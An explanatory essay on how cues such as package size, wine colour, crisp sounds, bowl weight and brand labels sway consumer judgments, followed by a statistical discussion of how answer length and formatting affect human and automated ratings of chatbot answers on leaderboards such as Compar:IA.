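McCormick, the largest seller of black pepper in the United States, allegedly cut the pepper in its tins by 25% in early 2015 but kept the tins the same size. It printed the new weight on them. A smaller rival, Watkins, sued under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets companies sue competitors over false advertising. Watkins alleged that McCormick had also kept the price the same, which would have raised the price per ounce by a third.

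In October 2016 a federal judge in Washington refused McCormick's request to dismiss the claim. The main reason, quoted by Tushnet (2016) in *In Re*, was that shoppers know how much space a product takes up but "may not know how that relates to its weight". Many had also bought the same tin for years, so its familiar size could mislead them by itself. The judge added that the slack-fill regulations contain no exception for accurate labels.

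The judge, Ellen Huvelle, later rejected a claim that McCormick and retailers had fixed prices. As Bittner reports, she reasoned that prices had stayed steady because McCormick had cut the fill to offset the rising cost of raw pepper. That explains why there was less pepper, but higher costs are not among the six permitted reasons for empty space. According to JD Supra, she later refused to let shoppers across the country sue as a single class, though she allowed some statewide classes. An update to an article by Burns (2016) records a class settlement in February 2020.

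The Junior Mints buyers lost in August 2018, when Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald held that no reasonable consumer would be misled, even if the empty space was nonfunctional. The front of the box gave the weight in large type. For all but the smallest size, a buyer could also calculate the number of mints from the back by multiplying the serving size by the number of servings. For the 3.5-ounce box, this is 12 × 3.5, or 42 mints. The judge refused to write "an embarrassing level of mathematical illiteracy" into the law in response to the objection that only an unusually diligent shopper would do this calculation.

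The plaintiffs cited the FDA, which had argued when it made the rule that an accurate net weight does not cure a misleading package, because otherwise the ban on misleading fill would be redundant. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York accepted that this reasoning matters under federal law. But private buyers cannot sue under the federal food act, so the plaintiffs had to rely on New York law, under which the test is whether the package as a whole would mislead a reasonable consumer.

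This difference in law explains part of the conflict between the two rulings. Huvelle could treat nonfunctional slack fill as deceptive because the federal regulation does, while Buchwald had to consider everything printed on the box. The products also differ. Most people can picture forty-two mints, but few could say how much of a tin three ounces of pepper should fill. McCormick had also changed the contents of a familiar package, so experienced buyers were more likely than new ones to be misled.

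Both judges ruled on motions to dismiss, before the parties had presented evidence of how shoppers read these packages. The experiments give some support to Huvelle's view of shoppers. Ordabayeva says that many people judge by the package instead of reading the size on the label. More directly, Chandon and Ordabayeva found that people expected a steeper discount on a larger size when the product had grown in three dimensions than when it had grown in one, whether or not they had size information. These findings do not refute Buchwald, because her test was what a reasonable buyer would conclude, and a typical buyer may not be reasonable in her sense.

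Other American courts have also split. In 2017, a federal court in California hearing a case about Mike & Ike and Hot Tamales sweets declined to assume that reasonable buyers would realise from the printed weight that a box held much less than its size suggested. BCLP's *Beware the Empty Space* reports that the court also rejected the argument that a buyer could have shaken the box to find out. But a suit over Junior Mints and Sugar Babies, which alleged 45% empty space, was dismissed in 2018. Truth in Advertising's *Boxes of Junior Mints®* records that the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in April 2020.

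### The German shower-gel tube

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (the Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH) took a stricter view in May 2024, in a case about a tube of Hydra Energy shower gel. The tube was transparent where it held gel and coloured where it was empty, so shoppers could not see the empty space. Two lower courts had found nothing misleading, but the BGH disagreed, even though the tube correctly stated its contents as 100 ml.

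The BGH held that the German rule protects buyers from mistaken beliefs about relative fill, meaning how full the package is. A picture can create such a belief even if it gives no sense of scale. The seller still had a good argument, because the case concerned online sales. Härting's *BGH judgement on deceptive packaging in online retail* reports the lower court's reasoning that the size of a tube might suggest a false quantity in a shop, but that online shoppers cannot tell from a picture how big the tube is and can only infer its size from the stated 100 ml.

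Wolf (2024), in *Mogelpackungen im Zeitalter nachhaltiger Verbrauchervorstellungen* (roughly, "deceptive packs in the age of sustainable consumer expectations"), agrees with the result but finds the reasoning incomplete. Online buyers who know they are getting 100 ml may not misjudge the value for money. Wolf thinks misjudging how full the tube is matters more clearly to people who want to avoid unnecessary packaging, even if they know how much gel they are buying.

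Unlike the FDA, the BGH uses a numerical threshold. For everyday products, a fill below 70% of the package's volume normally indicates deception. By that measure, the Junior Mints box, at 57%, would be suspect. Wolf objects that the figure comes from old administrative guidelines and cannot replace examining each product, because some goods need more space than others. The way the fill is measured can also be disputed, as in a 2025 case over crunchy muesli before LG Stuttgart, a regional court, where the defendant objected to measuring the muesli outside its packaging because it settles when poured out.

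Wolf also defends shoppers who do not read the label. Checking the quantity every time they buy butter would take more effort than it saves, so they can reasonably rely on the usual relation between a package and its contents. An expensive cream deserves a closer look. Similarly, the Austrian Supreme Court held in May 2024 that meeting a labelling duty does not generally protect a seller against a finding of deception (OGH, 2024).

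Shoppers can form these expectations from the usual packaging for a kind of product or from an earlier version of the same product. Expectations based on an earlier version were at issue in the pepper case and again in LG Bremen (2026), a case before another German regional court. The claimant there argued that when a nearly identical package with less in it soon replaces the old one, buyers see no difference and may assume the quantity is the same.

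Expectations can also change as empty space becomes common. In the Junior Mints case, Buchwald reasoned that slack fill is so widespread in snacks that buyers expect it. This is partly right, because a shopper who knows that boxes of sweets are usually 40% empty will not be fooled by one more. But the argument makes slack fill more acceptable the more it spreads. It also puts a maker who fills a smaller box to the top at a disadvantage, because shoppers will assume that this box is partly empty too. Similar pooling occurs with cheap advertising.

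The BGH had said in *Tiegelgröße* (2017), a case about the size of a product's outer packaging, that deception depends on what buyers expect of the particular product. In the shower-gel ruling, it reasoned that an informed buyer may expect companies to avoid wasteful packaging because German law requires them to. Wolf welcomes this as a way to keep buyers' expectations from falling as emptier packages gradually become accepted.

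## Colour, sound, weight and labels

A container can change how much it seems to hold and how its contents seem to taste. The colour of a drink, the noise a crisp makes when bitten, and the name on a bottle can also change how a product seems to taste. Marketing researchers class colour as an intrinsic cue because it belongs to the drink itself, but an odourless dye lets an experimenter change how a wine looks without changing how it smells.

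### A white wine dyed red

In *The Color of Odors*, Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu (2001) first analysed thousands of tasting notes from a French critic, a French guidebook, the American critic Robert Parker and a winemaker, using software that groups words by how often they occur together. In all four collections, the software's first split separated a vocabulary for red wines from one for whites. The smells also tended to be those of things similar in colour to the wine. In the French critic's notes, honey, lemon and grapefruit belonged entirely to the white vocabulary, while raspberry, cherry and blackcurrant belonged mostly to the red.

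Critics may describe red wines as smelling of red things because the wines do smell of them, or because the critics see the colour first and choose their words to suit it. To find out which, Morrot and his colleagues recruited 54 wine students at the University of Bordeaux for two sessions a week apart.

In the first session, each student smelled and tasted a white Bordeaux and a red one, listed words for their odours, and marked which wine had each odour more strongly. In the second session, the students got their own lists back in alphabetical order, without their earlier marks. They again assigned each word to one of two glasses, one that looked white and one that looked red. This time both glasses held the same white wine, and the red one was coloured with a pigment extracted from grapes.

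The students mostly described the dyed wine with the words they had used for the real red a week earlier, and mostly kept the white-wine words for the undyed glass.

This experiment did not test whether wine experts can tell red wine from white, though people often retell it as proof that they cannot. The tasters were undergraduates, and nobody asked them which kind of wine they were drinking. They also had to assign every word to one glass or the other. A student with "blackcurrant" on her list who smelled no blackcurrant in either glass, or the same trace in both, still had to choose one, and colour was the only obvious difference between the glasses. If she used colour to decide every word, her answers would look like those of someone who smelled a red wine. The results therefore show the direction of colour's effect on the students' descriptions but not its size, and they are compatible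 with students having smelled exactly what was there.

Morrot and colleagues say the effect occurs when people put a smell into words. Few languages have many words just for odours, so people name an object that smells similar, and the researchers suggest that seeing a colour influences which object they choose. But they also call the result a "real perceptual illusion", which a forced choice cannot establish. Their own work gives a reason for caution, because people who smelled wines without seeing them guessed the colour correctly about 70% of the time, against 50% by chance. *Beyond Sight* (Coman, Luchian and colleagues, 2025), whose tests included opaque glasses, likewise found that experienced tasters could distinguish white wines from red.

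The dye may not have been perfectly neutral either. The researchers tested it by giving 50 other people sets of three opaque glasses of the same wine, with the dye added to either one glass or two. The tasters found the odd one out in 120 of 300 attempts. Guessing would give 100 on average, and the researchers treated the difference as negligible. But the standard deviation for guessing is √(300 × 1/3 × 2/3), or about 8.2, so 120 is more than two standard deviations above the average, and guessing would produce a score that high only about 1% of the time. People would average 120 if they noticed a real difference in one attempt out of ten and guessed in the rest. Even a smell that faint can influence a forced choice, especially if a grape pigment smells slightly of red wine.

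### Ratings and black glasses

Twistel, Von Castell and Oberfeld-Twistel (2022), in *How to transform the odor of a white wine into a red*, ran a better test. Tasters rated how strongly they smelled each odour in a white wine, the same wine dyed red, and a real red, first with the colours visible and then in black glasses that hid them. They rated red-wine odours as stronger in the dyed wine than in the undyed one, so the effect does not depend on forcing a choice.

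When black glasses hid the colour, people still found some red-wine odours in the white wine, though weaker than in the red. Twistel and her colleagues therefore propose that a red colour draws attention to odours that are already present. If so, someone who reports cherries in a dyed white wine does smell them, and may smell them more vividly than before the wine was dyed. The ratings cannot confirm that the colour changed what people smelled, though, because a taster who smelled no difference could still mark "cherry" higher on seeing a red wine.

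Parr, White and Heatherbell (2003), in *The Nose Knows*, give a better idea of the effect's size. They tested 29 New Zealand wine experts, mostly winemakers, judges and people in the trade. Each expert sniffed a Chardonnay and a Pinot Noir and chose two words to describe each wine. They then rated 16 glasses on all four words by marking a 100 mm line from "absent" to "extreme". Each glass held the original Chardonnay, the Pinot Noir, the Chardonnay dyed gold to look older, or the Chardonnay dyed red. Half the glasses were clear and half were black.

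The experts described the red-dyed Chardonnay more accurately when they could not see it. The average shift in their ratings was about 0.74 times the standard deviation of the shifts across experts (√(15.76/29), calculated from the published statistics). If the shifts followed a normal distribution, colour shifted the ratings of roughly three experts in four in the expected direction. But even in clear glasses, the experts rated the dyed wine higher on their white-wine words than on their red-wine words.

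The gold dye had no clear effect, but the researchers say their method might have missed one. A deeper gold might lead an expert to expect more butter and oak but less fresh fruit, and these changes could have cancelled out because the researchers averaged each expert's white-wine words together.

The psychologists Wang and Spence gave 168 people a white wine, a rosé, and the white wine dyed to match the rosé, and asked them to pick words for the aroma and flavour of each from a list. People with tasting experience described the dyed wine much more like the rosé than like the undyed white. Participants also attributed red fruit to the dyed wine, especially to its flavour. Yet they liked it less than either of the others and found it harder to describe than the real rosé. People seem to have noticed that something was wrong but still used words that suited the colour. If colour had simply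 replaced what they smelled and tasted, the dyed wine should have been as easy to describe as the rosé.

These later experiments point in the same direction as the 2001 result but suggest a more moderate effect. Colour biases how people describe a wine, but they still respond to the wine itself.

### Whether expertise helps

Parr and her colleagues expected the dye to mislead experts more than novices, because someone who has never learned what a Pinot Noir smells like has little reason to expect particular smells from a red wine. When they repeated the experiment with 23 social drinkers, hiding the colour made no measurable difference to the novices' ratings of the dyed wine, which at first seemed to confirm the prediction.

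But the novices hardly distinguished the wine's odours. Their average ratings of the dyed wine for white-wine words and for red-wine words differed by no more than 10 mm on the 100 mm line. Parr and colleagues conclude that the red colour influenced the novices too, and left them unsure how to respond to it. This is doubtful, because hiding the colour should then have helped them, and it did not. More likely, they found the task very hard, as they told the experimenter, and had no skill for the misleading colour to interfere with.

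Expertise therefore makes people better at smelling what is in the glass, but it also gives them firmer expectations about what they ought to smell. Which effect matters more seems to depend on the task. In a 1963 experiment that Parr's team describe, food colouring in white wine affected experienced tasters' judgments of sweetness more than those of inexperienced drinkers.

Written descriptions of a wine's smell, such as "strawberry candy" or "petrol", affected experts less than social drinkers in a study summarised in International Wine Challenge's *How verbal descriptions enhance wine flavours*. But the experts still thought a Riesling was cheaper when its description mentioned petrol, and they found a wine more palatable when it was described as smelling of strawberry candy.

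Warning people about the cue may not stop it from influencing them. Parr and colleagues cite an experiment on flavoured drinks in which tasters learned beforehand that the colour might not match the flavour. The colour still influenced them significantly, as haze does in Kahneman's mountain example.

Black glasses protect more reliably against the influence of colour, although experts can partly get around them. In *Sensory Evaluation of Wine Aroma* (Nguyen and Durner, 2024), a panel of experts rated 48 undyed wines in black glasses and then in clear ones. Seeing the colour raised ratings for red fruit, dark fruit and oak in the red wines and lowered them in the whites. Ratings for citrus and green fruit generally fell in the reds and rose in the whites. The black glasses always came first, so practice may have changed some ratings, but practice alone would not obviously push red and white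 wines in opposite directions.

Three of the white wines were Chardonnays that smelled noticeably of oak. Even when the wines were served in black glasses, the experts rated these three higher for red and dark fruit than whites that had not been in oak. Nguyen and Durner suspect that the experts associated oak with red wine, inferred that these wines were red, and reported the fruit they expected in a red. Novices would be less likely to make this mistake, because it depends on knowing that red wines are often oaky.

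### Louder crisps and heavier bowls

Sound can affect judgments of food in a similar way. In *The role of auditory cues*, Zampini and Spence (2004) had 20 people bite into crisps while headphones played back the sound of each bite. When the researchers raised the volume, or boosted only the high frequencies, people rated the crisps as crisper and fresher. *Not the sound of silence*, an article from the food-science organisation IFT, puts the increase in crispness at about 15%.

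The sound of a bite is usually good evidence of crispness, because a stale crisp bends before it breaks and makes less noise. The volunteers therefore drew a reasonable conclusion from the misleading sound in their headphones. The experiment doesn't show whether the crisps felt different in the mouth. Part of what people mean by "crisp" is the sound, so a volunteer who felt no change in texture could honestly rate a louder crisp as crisper. The higher freshness ratings are easier to read as an inference, since nobody senses freshness directly.

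Weight can also be informative, because a denser yoghurt weighs more for the same volume. In *More than meets the mouth*, Piqueras Fiszman (2012) reports two experiments on weight that she ran with Spence. In one, which also involved other colleagues, 50 people in Oxford ate the same Greek-style yoghurt from three bowls that looked identical. Weights hidden under two of the bowls made them 300 and 600 grams heavier than the third. Participants held each bowl in one hand, ate a spoonful and rated the yoghurt on nine-point scales.

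| Median rating | 375 g bowl | 675 g bowl | 975 g bowl | Effect size | Agreement (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Expected price | 4 | 4.5 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Liking | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Flavour intensity | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The effect on flavour intensity was not statistically significant, but the other three effects were. The published effect sizes, in the fifth column, make the results look stronger than they are. Squaring each one gives Kendall's W, which measures how closely participants agreed when ranking the three bowls, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For density, W was 0.22. Heavier bowls tended to get higher ratings, but participants disagreed a lot. They agreed even less on liking.

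Another problem with the density result is that the scale ran from "very light" to "very heavy", so people holding a bowl of nearly a kilogram may have been partly describing the bowl. The second experiment avoided this by explaining density as something like thickness and using a scale from "not at all" to "extremely". It was also closer to ordinary packaging, with strawberry yoghurt in plastic bowls and only 75 grams of hidden lead. The 45 participants, recruited in Valencia, rated the yoghurt's density at an average of 4.64 out of 10 in the weighted bowl and 3.62 in the lighter one.

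Before tasting anything, the same participants had held each bowl and estimated how much pasta, crackers, cookies or grapes would be as filling as the yoghurt in it. They estimated larger portions for the heavier bowl. After one spoonful from each, 32 of the 45 expected the yoghurt from the heavier bowl to fill them up more, and 10 chose the lighter one. Because participants made the first estimate before eating, the weight must have influenced it through their expectations, and the density ratings may simply have followed from those expectations. Neither experiment measured how full anyone felt after a meal.

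Piqueras Fiszman points out that every participant handled both bowls. Shoppers do not always pick up two yoghurts to compare them, and the contrast may have made the weight more noticeable. Some participants may also have guessed the purpose of the experiment, a problem that a large sample does not solve. In *A large sample study on the influence of the multisensory environment* (Spence, Velasco and Knoeferle, 2014), almost 3,000 people rated a red wine from a black glass while the lighting and music changed. Each person went through four environments in seven or eight minutes, so many could have worked out what the experimenters were varying.

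The thesis also reports a small experiment on cutlery. People rated the same yoghurt as better and more enjoyable when they ate it with a stainless-steel spoon than with a plastic one made to look metallic. A steel spoon is no evidence about the yoghurt, so this result is harder to explain as a sensible inference than the weight result. The participants may have enjoyed the steel spoon more and attributed that enjoyment to the yoghurt.

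### Beer, cola and a few drops of vinegar

Labels affect judgements through what people already know or believe about a product. In *Influence of Beer Brand Identification on Taste Perception*, Allison and Uhl (1964) gave 326 regular beer drinkers bottles to try at home, first without labels and then with them. The drinkers generally could not tell the unlabelled beers apart and did not favour their usual brand. Once the bottles were labelled, they rated the beers higher and put their own brands ahead.

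Loyalty to a brand of beer therefore seems to depend little on its taste. But the experiment cannot show whether the labels made the beer more enjoyable or only reminded people which beer they were supposed to like. The drinkers also tried the labelled bottles second, so greater familiarity might explain some of the general rise in ratings, but not each drinker's preference for a particular brand.

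McClure and colleagues (2004) looked for the effect of a brand in the brain in *Neural Correlates of Behavioral Preference for Culturally Familiar Drinks*. Their 67 participants split about evenly between Coke and Pepsi when they tasted the two without labels. Some of them then tasted two cups of Coke, one labelled Coke and one that they believed might contain either cola. They tended to prefer the labelled cup. A Pepsi label had no clear effect in the same test.

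People in the scanner had more activity in brain regions associated with memory and deliberate control when they saw a picture of a Coke can before a sip of Coke. This suggests that they recalled what they associate with Coke, but it does not show that the drink gave them more pleasure. In the Caltech wine experiment, by contrast, people had more activity in a region associated with pleasantness when the price was higher.

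In *Try it, you'll like it*, Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006) varied when people learned that a drink contained an unpleasant-sounding ingredient, much as Siegrist and Cousin varied when people received a wine review. Pub customers compared an ordinary beer with "MIT brew", the same beer plus a few drops of balsamic vinegar. One group never learned about the vinegar, another learned before tasting, and a third learned just after tasting but before saying which beer they preferred.

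Among tasters who didn't know about the vinegar, 59% preferred the beer that contained it. That share fell to 52% among those who were told after tasting and 30% among those who were told before. About three-quarters of the drop from 59% to 30% therefore depended on being told before drinking, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the information changed how the beer tasted.

People may have been reluctant to revise an opinion they had already formed, as in the wine experiment, but that explanation is less convincing here. Learning that a beer contains vinegar is more surprising than hearing a bad review, and it would give most people a good excuse to change their answer, yet few did.

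A similar design could settle much of the argument about dyed wine. Tasters would smell the wine in a black glass, then see its red colour and choose words to describe the smell. If they chose cherry and blackcurrant, colour would be affecting the description, because they had already finished smelling. If they chose lemon and honey, the colour would have to be visible during the smelling to have its effect.

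The dye, the headphones and the hidden weights gave people false evidence, but the customers who heard about the vinegar learned something true about the beer. That fact was still a misleading guide to what they would enjoy, because most people who tasted the beer without knowing preferred it with the vinegar.

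## Length and formatting of chatbot answers

Shortening an answer without changing what it says is hard. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) instead had OpenAI's GPT-4 write answers with known flaws, including brevity, and measured how much each flaw lowered the answers' judged quality.

Wu and Aji used 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and left out mathematics, coding and creative writing, which call for expertise or depend on taste. For each question, GPT-4 wrote six answers of about 100 words. One was correct, one had a minor factual error, one had about three minor factual errors, and one had about three major ones. The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major ones were false facts and bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. In the other two answers, GPT-4 imitated learners of English, one who makes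 spelling mistakes and one who makes grammatical mistakes. It also wrote a version of each answer at about 50 words. Wu and Aji then read every answer and edited those that lacked the intended flaw.

Pairing the 12 kinds of answer in both left-right orders gave 5,280 comparisons (12 × 11 × 40). The judges were 377 American crowd workers, GPT-4 itself and Anthropic's Claude-1. Another 20 "experts" judged a sample of 200 pairs. Each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but they were not specialists in the topics.

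Wu and Aji turned these choices into ratings on the 400-point scale that leaderboards use. The table shows how many points each flaw took off an answer's rating, compared with a correct answer of about 100 words.

| Flaw | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 | 67 | 55 |
| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 138 | 276 | 138 |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 | 341 |
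| Spelling mistakes | 50 | 24 | 269 | 194 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 76 | 54 | 711 | 416 |
| Half the length | 121 | 133 | 386 | 268 |

Among crowd workers, halving the length lowered an answer's score by 121 points, so the longer answer should win about two-thirds of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Several major errors lowered the score by only 66 points, slightly less than bad grammar did. The crowd workers therefore tended to prefer a long answer with several major errors to a short, correct one.

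Wu and Aji describe this as a general bias, but their experts mostly did the opposite. Major errors lowered the experts' ratings twice as much as brevity did, and five times as much as bad grammar (270 versus 54). Major errors also lowered the two models' ratings more than brevity did, but bad grammar lowered them most. The experts' ratings are rough, because some kinds of answer appeared in only 28 of their comparisons, but the gap between major errors and bad grammar is probably too large to be chance.

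Crowd workers may have penalized factual errors so lightly because errors are harder to see than brevity. Anyone can tell that one answer is half as long as the other, but spotting an invented name takes a search, and readers may even mistake the name for useful detail. That doesn't explain the example of the ten cups of coffee. The workers had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, but nothing made them read carefully. But if they had clicked at random much of the time, all their penalties should have been smaller than the experts' by a similar proportion. Their penalty for brevity was nearly as large as the experts', while their penalty for major errors was only a quarter as large. They seem more likely to have compared how much each answer offered without checking whether it was true.

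The preference for longer answers also came partly from the researchers' criteria, which included level of detail. A 50-word answer usually has less detail than a longer one.

Wu and Aji then asked judges to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This helped GPT-4 a great deal. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its accuracy score by only 42 points, compared with 386 points in the overall rating, and a short correct answer now scored higher than a long one with several minor errors. Separate ratings did not help the crowd workers, who rated short correct answers (963) as barely more accurate than short answers with major errors (955). They also rated long correct answers 93 points higher for accuracy than short correct ones. This looks like attribute substitution, in which people asked about accuracy report their general impression instead. In the version published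 in 2025, Wu and Aji still found no significant improvement from separate ratings by crowd workers.

### Votes on Compar:IA

Real chatbot answers differ in many ways at once, none of them set by an experimenter. Zilinskas and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences statistically, using 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA in which the user chose a winner. About one conversation in nine continued after the vote, so they measured only the text the user could see when voting.

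They counted the bold text, headers, list items, code blocks and emoji in each answer, and measured its length, readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. Their main measure of variety was the number of different words divided by the total number, calculated within a moving window of 50 words. This is nearly unrelated to the length of the answer, whereas the same ratio for a whole text falls as the text gets longer and common words recur.

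They then added these features to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …

As before, a and b are the strengths of the two models. Each d is the difference between the two answers in one feature, in standard deviations, and each γ is the style coefficient for that feature. If γ is 0.104, having one standard deviation more of the feature multiplies an answer's odds of winning by exp(0.104), or about 1.11.

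| Feature | Measured alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The estimates shrink from left to right because these features usually occur together. Long answers tend to have more bold text and more lists, so the estimate for a feature measured alone includes some of the effect of the others. In the full model, shown in the last column, the effect of lists is too small to distinguish from zero. In that model, length raised the odds of winning by 8.3% and vocabulary variety by 16.8%, while readability made no clear difference.

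These effects are small for a single vote. Between two equally strong models, an 11% increase in the odds raises one model's chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%. But a model that uses a lot of bold text does so across many battles. If it were always one standard deviation ahead of its opponent in its use of bold, it would gain about 18 rating points (400 × log₁₀ 1.11), which can be worth several places when many models have similar ratings.

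Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, and two models from the French company Mistral fell 35 and 33. GPT-5.3, which is more concise, rose 43. Changes were similarly large on the public leaderboard, which uses a somewhat different adjustment and more recent votes. In July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

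Many people would find the adjusted ranking more plausible because they expect GPT-5.3 to beat Mistral Medium. That expectation comes from other rankings and prior beliefs, so Zilinskas and colleagues do not accept it as validation. They compared the rankings with benchmarks that do not depend on votes. If formatting only distracted voters, removing its influence should have brought the ranking closer to the benchmarks. Instead, across 38 models, the ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of performance, fell from 0.717 to 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and to 0.635 after also adjusting for length and language.

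Adjusting the ranking for formatting lowered its correlation with all seven benchmarks the researchers tried, though none of the drops was statistically clear. This gives no support to treating the adjusted ranking as the true one. It also does not show that the raw ranking is better, because benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding may miss much of what people want from an everyday answer, and the Epoch comparison did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings so that readers can see how much a model's position depends on the adjustment.

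### Larger and smaller estimates

The apparent effect of length differs greatly between datasets. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into a chat application, where users sometimes receive a second answer from another model during a conversation and choose between the two. The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than the other, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. If the two sides are otherwise equivalent, about 13% of votes were ties, and the longer answer won about 77% of the rest.

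This seems far larger than the 8.3% increase in odds on Compar:IA, but the figures measure different things. A gap of 2,000 tokens is nearly three times the median length of a Compar:IA answer, which is 691 tokens. Scale AI's percentages are also raw win rates, not adjusted for the strength of the models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote some of the longest answers and came first in the unadjusted ranking. Its wins would raise the win rate of longer answers even if people had voted for it because of its content. When Scale AI adjusted for length, Gemini fell to fourth. Users may have favoured its answers for their length, or the adjustment may have removed credit for thoroughness.

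The case for adjusting rankings is clearer for formatting than for length. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text through the interface that Scale AI used, and Scale AI chose not to ask them for markdown. Accounting for markdown alone moved o3 from ninth to fifth. Much of o3's disadvantage came from how Scale AI ran it, and a user of another application might have seen its answers properly formatted.

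In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found a much smaller length difference in Anthropic's public dataset of about 169,000 pairs of responses, which many developers have used to train reward models. The preferred responses averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words, compared with 32 words in the chatbot votes that Zhang and colleagues examined.

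Raters may have cared about length even though the average gap was small. In most of these pairs, the two responses were almost equally long, so even a strong preference for longer responses could produce only a small average gap. Anthropic's raters also judged whether responses were harmless. In answer to a dangerous request, they may have preferred a short refusal to detailed instructions, which would partly cancel out a preference for length elsewhere. Oprea and Bâra found that giving a reward model the length of each response raised its accuracy in predicting human choices from 72% to 75%. Information about toxicity raised it to 78%.

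How much people value extra length also depends on how long the answers already are. In the Compar:IA data, a standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers, but only by 6.3% among answers longer than the median. Going from 50 words to 100 can add a second piece of advice, while most readers of a 700-word answer already have what they need. The larger effect among shorter answers may be why brevity hurt answers so much in Wu and Aji's experiment.

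The voters also differ. Scale AI's users have a median age of 31, and 89% have been to college. Compar:IA requires no account, and *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports wide use in schools and universities. Natural science and education make up about a third of its prompts. A student who wants a lesson explained may welcome a long, well-organised answer more than someone who wants a quick fact.

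People doing the same task also disagree about length. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed ratings that 1,396 people from 75 countries gave to 29,347 answers. How much participants said beforehand that they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity did not predict how much length affected their ratings, but their complaints did. People who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. An average style coefficient therefore combines the preferences of people who want shorter answers with those of people who want longer ones.

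### Padding and completeness

An answer may be longer because it covers more or because it is padded with repetition, a restatement of the question and unnecessary warnings. These two kinds of length can't be told apart by word count alone.

A style coefficient for length can therefore be positive even if everyone dislikes padding. Suppose that 100 extra words raise an answer's odds of winning by 40% when they supply a missing step, but lower them by 10% when they are padding. If the two cases are equally common, 100 extra words raise the odds by about 12% on average (√(1.4 × 0.9) ≈ 1.12). A leaderboard that adjusts for length will then make the same deduction from both answers, removing some of the credit the complete answer earned and penalising the padded answer for padding that voters had already marked down.

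Some evidence suggests that people do distinguish the two. For *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) collected 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions that need an explanation. Most came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the researchers counted one comment as preferred to another if it appeared later but had a higher score. The rest came from Chatbot Arena and an earlier dataset with expert judgments.

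The researchers scored a sample of these answers on nine qualities, then fitted a statistical model that used the differences in those scores to predict which answer people preferred. Coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41). Conciseness also had a positive weight (0.17), so people tended to prefer answers that covered the question without wasting words. Factuality had a weight of only 0.05, in line with the behaviour of Wu and Aji's crowd workers.

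These weights may be unreliable. Language models scored the answers for coherence and completeness, and may score long answers too highly on completeness. Relevance received a negative weight (−0.31), which is unlikely to reflect a real preference for less relevant answers. The researchers suggest that wordy answers scored well on relevance but lost, though the negative weight may also result from including overlapping qualities in one statistical model.

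Jahan and colleagues also asked three language models to predict the human choices, and counted how often each wrongly picked the longer answer and how often it wrongly picked the shorter one.

| Automated judge | Chose long when people chose short | Chose short when people chose long |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 248 | 171 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 248 | 184 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 232 | 199 |

If mistakes in both directions were equally likely, chance would rarely produce the gaps for GPT-4o and Gemini but could easily produce Llama's. They may not have been equally likely, though. If people chose the short answer in most pairs, even an unbiased judge would make more mistakes in favour of long ones. From these counts, some automated judges seem to favour long answers more than people do, but the size of the difference is unclear. A developer who uses such a judge in place of people may get longer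 answers than users want, and reward models can exaggerate the preference further.

Measuring what readers learn is a better test of padding than counting their votes. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined conversations between students and an AI tutor.

In that study, each additional 100 words in the tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding, and about 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding, even after accounting for length. These results fit the distinction between useful substance and added length, but the tutor may have written more for students who were already struggling, so the extra words may not have caused the confusion.

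The Compar:IA votes may slightly reflect the same preference. Repetition makes an answer's vocabulary less varied, and variety mattered more in long answers (+16.5%) than in short ones (+4.5%). Voters may have been reacting to padding, which can build up more in a long answer. But varied vocabulary can also reflect technical terms or more specific content, and the researchers do not treat it as a measure of good writing.

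### Decoration and useful layout

Formatting raises a similar problem. Numbered steps can help someone follow a recipe, and bold type can help a reader find the one sentence they need, but bolding every third phrase only decorates the answer.

On Compar:IA, the effect of formatting on votes varied with the task. Code blocks raised an answer's odds of winning by 13.1% when the user had asked for code, but lowered them by 6.1% when the request was for a piece of writing. Bold text was strongly associated with winning in requests for advice (+38.9%) and summaries (+34.7%), but not clearly in translations, where there is usually nothing to emphasise. This suggests that voters respond partly to whether the formatting suits the task, and not only to how it looks. The evidence is tentative, because the researchers sorted prompts by keyword and about a third fitted none of their categories.

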